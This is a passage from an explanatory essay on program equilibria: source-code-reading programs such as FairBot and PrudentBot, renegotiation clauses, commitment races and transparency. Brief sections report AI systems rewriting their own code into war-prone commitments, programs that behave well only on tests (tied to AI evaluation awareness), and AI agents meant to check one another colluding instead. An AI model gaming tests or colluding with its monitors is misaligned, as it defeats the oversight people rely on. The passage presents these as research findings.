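With separate random sequences, the programs can't always punish together. In the earlier game with three pirates, everyone gets 10 by cooperating, a lone defector gets 14, and holding a defector to 9 requires both other pirates to hire lawyers. Suppose a pirate defects with probability 3/4. The other two each detect this at most 3/4 of the time, independently, so both hire lawyers at most 9/16 of the time, and the defecting pirate averages at least 10.75. Punishing by defection instead lowers that average only to about 10.66, which is still more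 than the 10 from cooperating, so full cooperation isn't an equilibrium.

Cleverer simulation, such as running the same opponent twice on fresh random numbers, can help in some games but not in the pirates' game. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, programs that analyze each other only by simulation can't sustain full cooperation in that game, assuming that no program uses running forever as a threat.

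Separate sequences are enough when each player's payoff is a sum of amounts, each depending on only one player's action. The prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of 4 has this form, since defecting always raises a player's own payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 3. With a temptation of 5 it doesn't, because defecting raises a player's own payoff by 2 against a cooperator but by 1 against a defector.

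### Which programs work together

A robust program would be of limited use if it cooperated only with others built on the same method. Oesterheld shows that DUPOC, CIMCIC, εGroundedFairBot and a modified PrudentBot all cooperate with one another. The case of DUPOC and εGroundedFairBot shows why proof and simulation can mix:

1. If DUPOC can prove that εGroundedFairBot cooperates, DUPOC cooperates.
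2. If DUPOC cooperates, εGroundedFairBot cooperates, whether it acts at once or copies.
3. So a proof that εGroundedFairBot cooperates would make it cooperate, and by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

PrudentBot has to be modified because εGroundedFairBot sometimes cooperates with always-defect and so fails PrudentBot's original second test. In Oesterheld's version, this test requires only a proof that the other program defects against always-defect with probability at least θ. Since εGroundedFairBot defects against it with probability 1 − ε, the two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If ε is 0.1, for example, θ can be 0.9 but not 0.95.

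The table gives each program's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma used here. For these payoffs, DUPOC and CUPOD have the same large proof limit, and FairBot and PrudentBot have no limit.

| Program | Against a copy | Against FairBot or DUPOC | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| FairBot or DUPOC | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
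| CUPOD | 1 | 3 against FairBot, 0 against DUPOC | 3 | 1 |
| εGroundedFairBot, ε = 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.9 |

CUPOD does better against FairBot than against DUPOC. To prove that FairBot defects, CUPOD would have to prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't do, so CUPOD's search fails and it cooperates. FairBot's search has no limit, so FairBot can prove that CUPOD's search fails, and it cooperates too.

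None of the robust programs gets cooperation from CliqueBot, so a player who expects CliqueBot still has to copy its text exactly.

The choice between proof and simulation depends mostly on what the other program looks like. DUPOC cooperates only when it can verify that the other program will cooperate, so it defects against a cooperative program whose code is too tangled to verify. Cooper and colleagues note that if the opponent is a large neural network, proving anything about its output may be impossible. εGroundedFairBot only has to run the network, and it responds the same way to any two programs that behave alike. For two players who can run each other's programs, it is probably the easiest robust choice, as long as the temptation payoff is well below 6.

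### When computing costs something

Proof search takes a lot of computation if a program tries every string in alphabetical order, because the number of strings grows exponentially with their length. Critch and colleagues reply that their theorems don't depend on the order. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. But the proof has to fit the programs, so a ready-made proof helps less as their designs differ more. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs with a better search method could cooperate on an ordinary computer. Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs would do instead of running them, because the full searches would be impractical.

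Simulation has a milder version of the problem. Cooper and colleagues' programs halt with probability 1, but for small ε their expected running time is infinite because they repeat the same simulations. If they store and reuse each result, the expected time is finite and grows only polynomially in 1/ε.

So far, the time a program takes to run hasn't affected the players' payoffs. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) multiplies a player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps that player's program takes and δ is slightly below 1. A player whose program never halts gets zero. With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², a million steps reduce a payoff of 3 to 2.999997, and about 1.1 trillion steps reduce it to 1. An alphabetical proof search would take that many steps before it had tried every string of 40 binary digits, which is about five characters of ordinary text.

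Cooperation is still possible under this discounting. Fortnow's programs compare texts, as CliqueBot does. If the texts differ, they simulate the deviator's program and choose the action that is worst for the deviator. A deviator can't avoid this punishment by simulating the punisher in return, because its program would never halt and would earn nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the punished deviator gets at most 1.

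Because the punisher can condition on the action the deviator's program outputs, it can sometimes push the deviator's payoff below the usual minimax value. In the earlier examples, the trend-setter could guarantee an average payoff of 2 when the copier had to guess. A copier that simulates the trend-setter's program can always match its action, which leaves the trend-setter with a payoff of 1.

Fortnow's general theorem shows that programs can get arbitrarily close to any payoffs above this lower floor, including those that require correlated actions, provided δ is close enough to 1. It requires that each player *could* earn more than a pure-strategy version of the minimax value, because a player who would lose nothing by skipping the computation would skip it. In the unequal split where player 1 got exactly 1, for example, any payoff lost to computing would make player 1 defect at once,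 so the designer has to offer slightly more than 1.

FairBot does worse when computation reduces a program's payoff. Suppose each program loses a small amount c for each layer of proof in its reasoning. Always-cooperate and always-defect lose nothing, FairBot loses c, and PrudentBot loses 2c because it also reasons about how other programs search for proofs. The best reply to FairBot is now always-cooperate, which gets 3 where FairBot would get 3 − c. The best reply to always-cooperate is always-defect. The best reply to PrudentBot is FairBot, which cooperates with it and loses only c, while a second PrudentBot would lose 2c. If each player submits one of these four programs without randomising, the only equilibrium is for both to submit always-defect, however small c is.

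Fortnow's programs avoid this problem because they punish anyone who skips the inspection. A player who replaces the agreed text with always-cooperate saves a few steps of computation but gets a payoff of 0. The tolerance that makes FairBot robust also leads it to cooperate with always-cooperate, so the other player has no reason to spend computation on checking.

Players who randomise can recover most of the loss. If c is below 2/3, there is an equilibrium among these four programs in which each player submits always-cooperate with probability c/2, PrudentBot with probability c/3, and FairBot the rest of the time. With c = 0.06, the probabilities are 3% for always-cooperate, 2% for PrudentBot and 95% for FairBot. All three earn 2.94 on average, while always-defect would earn 1.12. PrudentBot makes up the payoff it loses to extra reasoning by exploiting the few programs that always cooperate,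 and the risk of meeting PrudentBot discourages players from submitting always-cooperate more often.

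## Preventing clashes between programs that demand different outcomes

FairBot and εGroundedFairBot can cooperate with programs whose source code differs from their own, but both are designed to reach mutual cooperation. Program equilibria can also sustain other outcomes in the prisoner's dilemma, and the players rank these outcomes differently.

In one split, one player always cooperates and averages 1.5, while the other, favoured player cooperates half the time and averages 4. The *Row text* is the matching program for the version of this split that favours Row, and the *Column text* is the one for the version that favours Column. Each program plays its part of the split against an identical text and defects against any other.

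| Row submits | Column submits the Row text | Column submits the Column text |
|---|---|---|
| **Row text** | 4, 1.5 | 1, 1 |
| **Column text** | 1, 1 | 1.5, 4 |

If each player submits the text that favours them, the texts differ, so both programs defect and each player gets 1. Both players would have done better with either split, or with two CliqueBots, which would have given them 3 each.

### Why equilibrium analysis doesn't exclude a clash

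The clash isn't a program equilibrium, because Row could have got 1.5 by submitting the Column text. But equilibrium only requires each program to be a best response to the one the other player submitted. It doesn't explain how players who write their programs separately come to expect the right program from each other.

Suppose Row thinks Column will give way and submit the Row text with probability q, and will otherwise insist and submit the Column text. Row expects 4q + (1 − q) = 1 + 3q from insisting and q + 1.5(1 − q) = 1.5 − 0.5q from giving way. Insisting is better whenever q is above 1/7, and the same is true for Column. So if each player thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other will give way, both will insist and both will get 1.

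In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study such cases with a weaker concept, *subjective equilibrium*. Each player's program must be the best given that player's beliefs, which may be wrong.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players whose programs clash only miss a possible gain, since they would have got 1 each without programs. In other games, the power to commit can leave players worse off than if they had never had it. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do it at the same moment, neither can swerve any longer and they crash.

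It is tempting to submit a program that insists on its own favourite outcome but backs down against an opponent that can't. DiGiovanni and colleagues show the trouble with this in their Scheduling Game, where two people meet only if they choose the same time slot:

| Slots chosen | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Both choose slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Both choose slot 3 | 1 | 1 |
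| They choose different slots | 0 | 0 |

If a program gives way only to programs that never give way, the other player has a reason to submit one that never does. Suppose player 1 expects player 2's program to choose slot 2 unless it reads the text "always slot 1", in which case it chooses slot 1. Player 1 then does best by submitting "always slot 1", for a payoff of 3. If player 2 expects a similar program from player 1, player 2 submits "always slot 2". The players then don't meet, and both get 0.

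### Talking first and using standard contracts

The players could talk before submitting their programs. Kalai and colleagues imagine a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office with a large stock of contracts, each of which takes effect only if both sign it. Kalai and colleagues think the two would be unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but fairly likely to do so if they could talk, even if nothing they said was binding. This is an informal remark based on what people do in practice, not one of their theorems.

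Talking beforehand can prevent a clash because the players agree on which program text to submit. If Row and Column agree to submit the Column text, Row gets 1.5 by keeping the agreement and 1 by submitting the Row text instead, so Row has no reason to break it. An unenforced promise to cooperate would not hold in the same way.

However, players who talk can still disagree about which text to choose. Row can announce that it will submit the Row text whatever Column says, and Column can announce the same about the Column text. If neither believes the other, they are in the same position as before they talked. Talk is most useful when the players care more about matching than about which text they match on, as with two spellings of CliqueBot.

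A standard contract narrows the choice. If the interpreter offers CliqueBot as the usual form, a player who expects the other to use it has no reason to write anything else. Whoever writes the standard form has considerable influence over the split, so it helps if the game has an obviously fair outcome, as the prisoner's dilemma does. If the game has no such outcome, the form could contain a lottery, like the one with sealed envelopes.

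### Accepting a range of outcomes

A program could also list several acceptable targets and play one that is on the other program's list too. If Row and Column each list their own favourite split and mutual cooperation, they both cooperate and get 3 each.

However, a long list weakens the player's position. Suppose Column expects Row's program to accept anything from (4, 1.5) to (1.5, 4). Column then does best to submit a program that accepts only (1.5, 4). If Row expects Column to be just as accommodating, Row will submit a program that accepts only (4, 1.5), and the programs will clash again. The players need some way to accept a compromise after a clash without encouraging each other to cause the clash.

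### Safe Pareto improvements

One outcome is a *Pareto improvement* on another if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. A *safe Pareto improvement* is a change to the players' programs that leaves nobody worse off whichever programs they started with, and somebody better off in at least some cases. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea for players who send delegates and can't assign probabilities to what the delegates will do. In an example from DiGiovanni and colleagues, two parties who would otherwise fight over a territory tell their delegates to accept a lottery instead. Each party's chance of winning the lottery equals its chance of winning the war, so each keeps the same chance of getting the territory and avoids the losses from fighting.

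DiGiovanni and colleagues build such improvements out of *renegotiation programs*. Each player writes a default program, such as the Row text, and wraps it in a clause that proposes a replacement for each bad outcome. The complete program works as follows:

1. If the other program has no such clause, run the default program against it.
2. If it has one, work out what the two default programs would do against each other.
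3. If both clauses propose the same replacement for that outcome, play one's part of the replacement.
4. Otherwise, play the default action.

Suppose both clauses replace mutual defection with mutual cooperation. If the defaults are the Row text and the Column text, both defaults would defect, so the complete programs cooperate and each player gets 3 instead of 1. If both defaults are the Row text, the players still get 4 and 1.5, because no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other.

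If Row adds the clause while Column's program stays the same, Row does at least as well as before when Column's program proposes the same replacement. Otherwise Row's program falls back on its default, and Row does as well as before provided that Column's program doesn't treat Row worse for having the clause. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that players are certain they won't be treated worse for this. They also assume that a player who expects the same payoff with and without a clause will include it, so under these assumptions Row will include the clause.

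They consider the no-punishment assumption mild, since players have no obvious reason to punish an offer that leaves them no worse off. But exact text matching violates it even when neither player intends to punish. If Column submits plain CliqueBot and Row submits CliqueBot inside a renegotiation clause, the texts differ and Row gets 1 instead of 3. To avoid this, the players would need a standard form for the clause and programs that ignore it when comparing texts.

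The clause also creates moral hazard, as insurance does when insured people take more risks. With the clause in place, Row expects 4q + 3(1 − q) = 3 + q from insisting and 3q + 1.5(1 − q) = 1.5 + 1.5q from giving way. Insisting is now better for every q, because a clash no longer hurts Row. If Row was confident that Column would give way without the clause, Row would prefer not to have the clause available, since Column will now insist too and Row will get 3 instead of 4.

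The Center on Long-Term Risk, the London research organisation where DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé did this work, discusses the problem in a 2026 research agenda. It expects players to accept a safe Pareto improvement only if accepting it doesn't lead the other side to demand more. There are at least two ways to make this precise. The first test is whether a player demands more when the other side has a clause than when it doesn't. A player that demands 60% of a pie either way passes. The second test is whether the player demands more than it would have if it had known in advance that the other side would have no clause. The same player fails this test if it would then have demanded only 50%. The agenda leaves open which test matters.

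### The payoff floor

The clauses must also specify the same replacement. In the Scheduling Game, one player's clause might replace a missed meeting with slot 3 and the other's with a coin toss between slots 1 and 2. Neither replacement then takes effect, and the players face the original bargaining problem again, this time over which replacement to specify.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the problem by letting each program name a set of acceptable replacement outcomes. If the sets overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks an outcome from the overlap. The rule must never pick an outcome if another in the overlap improves on it. The players have to use the same rule, but they have no reason to disagree about which one, because they can compensate for any rule by adjusting their sets.

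They then prove a lower bound on the players' payoffs, which they call the *Pareto meet minimum*. An outcome is efficient if no other outcome is a Pareto improvement on it. Each player's bound is their lowest payoff in any efficient outcome. In the Scheduling Game, the efficient outcomes are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. Each player's lowest payoff among these is 1, which is also what slot 3 gives them.

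Suppose the default programs miss each other and would leave both players with 0. The construction reaches the floor like this:

1. Player 1 adds to its set every outcome that gives player 2 exactly 1 and gives player 1 at least 1. These run from slot 3, worth (1, 1), through lotteries to slot 1, worth (3, 1).
2. Player 2 adds the mirror image, from (1, 1) to (1, 3).
3. The two additions have only (1, 1) in common, so if the sets contain nothing else, the programs choose slot 3.

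Player 1 concedes little by making this addition, because none of the added outcomes gives player 2 a higher payoff than accepting slot 1 would. If player 1 had also added the coin toss, with its payoff of 2 for each side, player 2 could have removed slot 1 from its own list and insisted on the toss.

The set of outcomes a program accepts has to depend on the other program. Suppose player 2's program would have settled for slot 1 with probability 2/3 and no meeting otherwise, which is worth 2 to player 1 and 2/3 to player 2. If player 1 accepts slot 3 against every opponent, the rule may pick slot 3, and player 1 would get 1 instead of 2. Player 1 should therefore add only outcomes that are at least as good for both players as the one they would otherwise have reached.

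The theorem's second assumption about beliefs is that each player is certain the other's program won't respond to these additions by withdrawing outcomes it would otherwise have accepted. Under this assumption, adding the outcomes never lowers a player's expected payoff. It may not raise it either, so DiGiovanni and colleagues also assume that players break ties in favour of the larger set. If both players make the additions, both get at least the floor, even if their beliefs about each other were badly wrong.

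The floor can't be raised without stronger assumptions. DiGiovanni and colleagues considered programs that renegotiate for many rounds and improve the outcome for both players in every round. If each player expects the other to concede almost everything in the last round, both will still offer very little and finish just above the floor.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the floor does not help. One player exploiting the other is an efficient outcome that leaves the exploited player with 0, so the floor is 0, while a clash already pays 1. Counting only efficient outcomes that give both players at least their minimax value would raise the floor to 1, which is still no better than a clash. Players in this game should write mutual cooperation into their clauses. The floor helps in games where a clash is worse than giving in completely.

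The proof also depends on an assumption that its authors now doubt. *Update for readers*, a note attached to their plain-language account of the result, credits Lukas Finnveden with the objection and calls the argument against punishment "pretty questionable" as it stands. The problem, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda, is that the program offers its fallback to any opponent that uses the same kind of renegotiation, however aggressively, so the opponent has little to lose by bargaining harder. In the Scheduling Game, for instance, player 2 would get 1 whether it conceded or failed to agree, so it might as well insist on slot 2.

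The proposed repair is to offer the fallback only to programs that don't bargain harder because of it. To check this, a program must work out how its opponent would have responded to a different text, which is possible in a program game but may not be elsewhere. The agenda describes the repair as apparently straightforward but not yet confirmed, so designers should treat the floor as promising but not guaranteed.

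### Commitment races

So far the players have submitted their programs at the same time. Suppose instead that Column can make an irrevocable announcement a day early that it will submit the Column text. Row then gets 1.5 by submitting the same text and 1 otherwise, so Row submits it too and Column gets 4. Row would like to make the opposite announcement first.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that the advantage of committing first can push players to commit before they have thought properly. His argument concerns agents that choose purely by the expected consequences of their actions. Such an agent gives in to a threat once it knows the threat is credible, so learning about other agents' commitments can weaken its bargaining position, and it may do better to commit before it finds out. "First" here means before learning of the others' commitments, which need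 not be earlier in time.

All the agents would benefit if everyone waited and learned more, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the others. In Kokotajlo's example, two advanced AI systems each alter their own code to punish anyone who bullies them. Their definitions of bullying differ slightly because they use different standard formulas for a fair bargain. When they meet years later, each makes a demand that the other counts as bullying, and their commitments lock them into a war that neither wanted.

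Kokotajlo argues that even agents clever enough to do this could miss the danger, because they are under pressure to commit before they know enough to see it. He grants that they would weigh this pressure against the benefits of thinking longer, and he isn't certain that the problem is serious. Agents that can bind themselves also have more reason to hesitate than agents that can change their minds later.

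A conditional commitment can reduce the damage from clashing demands. If Column's early announcement includes a renegotiation clause, Column keeps its demand, but a clash with a Row that committed just as hastily need not end in the worst outcome. The clause also makes it less urgent for either player to find out what the other will demand. But a player has to think of the clause before committing, and a crude early commitment may rule it out.

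DiGiovanni and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover races, because it assumes that the players choose their programs independently. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument still holds without this assumption, but says this needs checking.

Sealed submissions prevent a race inside the program game, since neither player can show the other a final text. They don't stop a player from making a binding side bet with a third party beforehand, as Schelling's house buyer did. An interpreter could weaken such bets by keeping every submitted text permanently secret, because the third party then couldn't check the text to see whether the player had kept to the bet, though the players' actions might still reveal this.

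### When a program needs facts that the other player hides

All of this assumes that both players know the payoffs. In practice, a program may need information that only the other player has before it can choose a sensible target.

Players who want the same outcome can signal what they know through their choice of program. Kalai and colleagues describe a treasure that is equally likely to be in any of three places and takes two people to dig up. Player 1 lives at the first place and player 2 at the second, and each knows only whether the treasure is at their own home. If they can't communicate, they meet at the treasure at most two times in three. Suppose instead that each player can choose between a stubborn device and a flexible one. The stubborn device keeps its player at home. The flexible device sends its player to the other player's home if the other device is stubborn, and to the third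 place if it is also flexible. If each player picks the stubborn device when the treasure is at home and the flexible one otherwise, they always meet at the treasure.

When interests conflict, a player may prefer to mislead. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory without knowing whether country 2's army is strong or weak. If country 2 refuses, they fight. Suppose the territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak. A strong country 2 then accepts any share of at least 0.6, and a weak one accepts any share of at least 0.2.

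An offer of 0.6 always leaves country 1 with 0.4. An offer of 0.2 leaves it with 0.8 if country 2 is weak, but leads to war if country 2 is strong, and war is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to country 1. The low offer is better for country 1 if it thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below two-thirds. If country 1 makes the low offer and country 2 is strong, the countries fight and waste 0.2 between them.

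A strong country 2 would normally want to admit inspectors to prove its strength. In this example, though, the inspectors would also find out where its defences are weakest, and country 2 couldn't stop country 1 from using that information to launch a sneak attack. If the attack would do enough damage, country 2 keeps the inspectors out and the war goes ahead, even though country 2 could have disclosed its strength.

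DiGiovanni and Clifton let each player's device read the other devices, then choose an action and decide whether to reveal its owner's private information. Country 2's device can be written to open the country to inspection only if country 1's device is bound to offer an agreed share and not to attack. The agreed share for country 2 might be 0.7 if its army proves strong and 0.3 if it proves weak, which in either case gives each country 0.1 more than it would get from war.

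They prove that such devices can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player, whatever its private information, at least what the others could hold it to without revealing their own private information. These include every efficient outcome. The theorem requires verifiable disclosure, meaning that a player can withhold information but can't lie about it. In earlier work by Françoise Forges, players could make conditional commitments but couldn't disclose private information, and an agreement also had to give nobody a reason to misreport it. Verifiable disclosure removes that restriction.

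These devices recognise only one another, as CliqueBots do, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also give a more tolerant program based on εGroundedFairBot. It usually simulates the other programs to check that they disclose their information and play their part. With a small probability, it discloses or cooperates without completing these checks. The programs share random numbers so that they all stop simulating at the same time.

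The occasional unchecked cooperation makes the program slightly exploitable. A player can gain at most u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1) by deviating, where u is the highest payoff in the game. If u is 5, this is about 0.10 for ε = 0.01 and about 1.17 for ε = 0.1. A smaller ε reduces this gain but makes the simulations run much deeper, because they are certain to stop only after two successive random numbers fall below ε. That takes about 110 levels on average when ε is 0.1, and about 10,100 when it is 0.01.

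Showing the other player one's source code may reveal private information before any program has decided whether to disclose it. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping that information in a separate module, so that a player can show the code for its strategy without it. They also suggest that AI agents put copies of themselves in a sealed box. The copies read each other in full but report only the chosen actions and whatever the programs have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything more, the box deletes its contents.

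## Judging whether players can bind themselves and supplying what is missing

A program equilibrium holds only if the text of each player's program determines what that player does. A proposal for a real program game can fail to meet this condition in four ways, and a reviewer can check for each.

| Test | How a game fails it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Does somebody carry out the programs' outputs? | A player reads "cooperate" on the printout and defects anyway | Let the interpreter control the actions, or penalise players who depart from the outputs |
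| Is the text that the other side reads the text that runs? | A player shows one program and runs another, or leaves the part that decides out of the text | Have the interpreter keep one copy of each program, and both show and run that copy |
| Can the other side read enough of the text? | A program that will defect looks just like one that will cooperate | Use short programs in a standard form, or inspect some of them thoroughly |
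| Is the text final once the other side has read it? | A player amends the text, or persuades whoever holds it to release them | Set a deadline, and run all the programs again if any text changes |

Suppose the two programmers with disk space to share send their programs to a server that controls both disks. This arrangement passes the first test. It fails the second if one program calls a routine on its owner's own machine, because the owner can edit that routine without changing the text that the other program reads. It fails the third if one program is a million lines of tangled code, and the fourth if a programmer can call the server's administrator and have his disk closed.

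Players can exchange as many drafts as they like, provided the server makes both programs read each other again after the last change. If Row replaces its text, Column's CliqueBot compares the new text with its own at that reading and defects if they differ, so Row gains nothing. The lottery with sealed envelopes is an exception, because its numbers have to stay hidden.

Revisions that both players want can also do damage. If two texts don't match, both programs defect and each player gets 1. Both players would then like to try again and get 3. But if the server allows this, a mismatch no longer hurts either player, so Row can cause one deliberately to push for the split that gives it 4. The server should refuse a second attempt even when both players ask for one.

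### When players can sometimes override

Players who can always override their programs end up defecting, as shown earlier, but real controls may fail only some of the time. Suppose that after the programs have run, each player independently has a probability q of getting an unseen chance to replace its program's output. A player who gets the chance will defect, since defecting pays more whatever the other does. If both have submitted CliqueBot, each player expects

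3(1 − q)² + 5q(1 − q) + q² = 3 − q − q².

At q = 0.1, this payoff is 2.89. If a player submits a different text, the other program defects and that player gets at most 1, so two CliqueBots remain an equilibrium for any q below 1.

The result changes if only player 2 can override. Player 1 then gets 3 when player 2 is bound and 0 when player 2 overrides, an average of 3 − 3q. Player 2 averages 3 + 2q. When q exceeds 2/3, player 1 expects less than 1 and does better by submitting always-defect instead. The table, calculated from these formulas, compares the two cases.

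| q | Both may override: each gets | Only player 2 may: player 1 gets | Only player 2 may: player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.89 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.56 | 1, after withdrawing | 1 |

It also matters when the players learn whether they can override. If each finds out before submitting, a player who knows it will be bound expects 3 − 3q, like player 1 above, and stops cooperating at the same value of q. Two players with equally unreliable controls can therefore cooperate at q = 0.8 only if neither knows in advance whose control will fail.

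So far q has represented a fault in the machinery. If players can instead secretly choose whether to be bound, cooperation collapses. When the other player overrides with probability r, keeping an override raises a player's payoff by 2(1 − r) + r = 2 − r, which is at least 1. Each player therefore keeps an override and knows that the other has done the same.

Cooperation can survive hidden overrides if a player must give up enough payoff to get one. Call that amount k. If k is above 2, an override isn't worthwhile even against a player who is certain to cooperate. If k is between 4/3 and 2, there is an equilibrium in which both players submit CliqueBot and each secretly gets an override with probability 2 − k. At k = 1.5, for example, each does so half the time and expects a payoff of 1.5. Below 4/3, a player who submitted CliqueBot and stayed bound would expect less than 1 and would prefer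 to submit always-defect. An auditor should therefore ask what a player would have to give up to get round the controls, since a good record may only mean that nobody has yet had a reason to try.

### When programs misread each other

Exact comparison of two texts is reliable, but a program that has to judge a long or partly hidden text will make mistakes. Let e be the probability that a program takes a genuine copy for something else and defects, and let f be the probability that it takes a defector for a copy and cooperates. Two genuine copies that misread each other independently get 3 − e − e² each, by the same calculation as before. A defector gets 5f + (1 − f) = 1 + 4f. Cooperation therefore needs

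1 + 4f ≤ 3 − e − e².

The highest f can be is 1/2 when e is zero, about 0.47 when e is 0.1, and about 0.31 when e is 0.5. As a rule of thumb, when e is small, a program has to recognise a copy about twice as often as it mistakes a defector for one.

False alarms lower the players' expected payoffs every time they play. In equilibrium nobody submits a defector, so f doesn't affect payoffs as long as it stays below the limit. A designer should therefore get f safely under the limit first and then reduce e as far as possible.

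The relevant f is the rate at which the best-disguised defector passes, because a player can try many programs in private and submit the one most likely to pass. Testing a random sample of defecting programs would underestimate it.

Misreading also makes the size of the temptation payoff matter, so an inspection method that is good enough for small stakes may be useless for large ones. When two CliqueBots compared texts exactly, raising the temptation from 5 to 500 left the equilibrium intact. With misreading and a temptation of 500, a defector who passes with probability f gets 1 + 499f, so for the equilibrium to hold, f can't exceed about 0.4%, even if e is zero.

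### How much transparency cooperation needs

The *transparency* of a program game is how much each program can learn about the other before it acts. Duclaux and colleagues model everything between full transparency and none. Each program receives a belief about the other program instead of its text. The belief is a list of programs that the other player might have submitted, with a probability for each. It might come from a few test questions, or from knowing only that both programs belong to the same family of AI models. A designer decides what the beliefs reveal.

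They then identify a condition under which such beliefs are useless. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program it might submit and any belief that program might receive, it could substitute another program that looks the same to the other player and plays whichever action the player wants. If both players have undetectable deviations, and neither randomises over programs, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the base game. In any such equilibrium, a player could swap its program for one that looks the same but plays a best response to the other player's action. The other program would receive the same belief and act as before, so the swap would benefit the player unless it was already playing a best response. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium outcome is then mutual defection.

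Information about a program therefore helps only if it shows what the program will do. Knowing who wrote it or how long it is doesn't help if the author could have written a defector that fit the same description.

Testing a program from outside has a similar weakness. If Column knows only how Row's program behaved on certain test inputs, Row can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and defects on all others. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing deters this only if the program can't tell the real interaction from a test. They connect the problem to AI systems that can recognise when they are being evaluated.

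Their simulations test how much transparency is enough. They use a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1 and a library of eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD, always-cooperate and always-defect. A *caution* level sets how much evidence a program needs before it cooperates. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperates if its belief gives at least 80% probability to opponents it would cooperate with if it knew their identity. Transparency, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the belief removes. Programs tend to confuse opponents that behave alike in one set of simulations and opponents with similar code in the other.

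In both sets, full cooperation appears suddenly at a threshold, and the threshold rises with caution:

| Caution | Threshold when programs that behave alike look alike | Threshold when programs with similar code look alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a caution of 0.8 and behavioural beliefs, every equilibrium is mutual defection when transparency is 0.47, but a fully cooperative equilibrium exists when it is 0.48. Duclaux and colleagues also simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Every population at or above the transparency threshold ended in full cooperation. Below it none did, and nearly all ended in mutual defection, though some with low transparency cycled without settling.

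The low thresholds are encouraging for cooperation, but we can't assume they hold in other games. Players in the simulation choose from only eight programs, none designed to pass for a cooperator. A player who could write new code might take a cooperative program and change the one line that matters. This is especially worrying for the figure of 0.07, where programs are hard to tell apart because their code is similar. The simulation's payoffs are also more favorable to cooperation than those used here. If programs never misread a genuine copy, cooperation in the simulation survives as long as a defector passes at most two times in three, compared with one in two here. Finally, the thresholds depend on an assumption about the unsolved problem of proof length described earlier. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but there is no longer a single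 threshold.

Duclaux and colleagues are more interested in preventing cooperation. In their motivating example, AI agents that are supposed to check one another's work might collude instead, so a designer would want to keep transparency below the threshold.

### Instructions that the other side can't see

Economists have long studied players who send agents with instructions or incentive contracts. Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991), in *Observable Contracts*, show that when everyone can see the contracts, any outcome that can't be improved for one player without hurting another can become the unique *subgame-perfect* equilibrium. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, nobody relies on a threat they wouldn't carry out.

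Economists have disagreed about whether a contract matters when the other side can't see it. According to Kalai and colleagues, Katz and Shapiro argued in 1985 that unobserved delegation couldn't really change a game's equilibrium, while Fershtman and Kalai argued in 1993 that it could change the payoffs drastically.

Much of the disagreement is about which equilibria to count. According to Koçkesen and Ok's *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts* (2002), Katz proved that delegating to agents under unobservable contracts does not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes. But when players move in turn, some Nash equilibria rest on empty threats, and theorists usually discard them. An agent's contract can make such a threat credible and so restore a discarded outcome.

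In their example, player 1 makes player 2 a low or a high offer. If player 2 accepts the low offer, player 1 gets $5 and player 2 gets $1. If player 2 accepts the high offer, player 1 gets $1 and player 2 gets $5. If player 2 refuses, both get nothing. Player 2 would like to threaten to refuse the low offer, but wouldn't carry out the threat, so player 1 makes the low offer.

Now suppose player 2 can pay an agent to play in its place. A *tough* contract pays the agent for refusing a low offer or accepting a high one. A *weak* contract pays the agent for accepting either. Player 1 sees that there is an agent but can't read the contract. It makes a low offer only if it thinks the contract has at least a one-in-five chance of being weak. But player 2 has no reason to pay an agent merely to accept a low offer, so player 1 can infer that the contract is tough and make a high one. Koçkesen and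 Ok admit that there are other equilibria, in which player 1 doesn't draw this inference and player 2 doesn't hire an agent, but consider these less reasonable.

None of this helps in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which has a single Nash equilibrium and so no discarded outcome for a hidden contract to restore. The example also requires that player 2 and the agent can't renegotiate. After a low offer, both would gain if player 2 cancelled the tough contract and paid the agent slightly more to accept.

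Katz also found in *Game-Playing Agents* (1991) that terms included only to motivate an agent or to share risk can commit the agent as a side effect. An opponent could presumably guess these terms from the nature of the job without seeing the contract.

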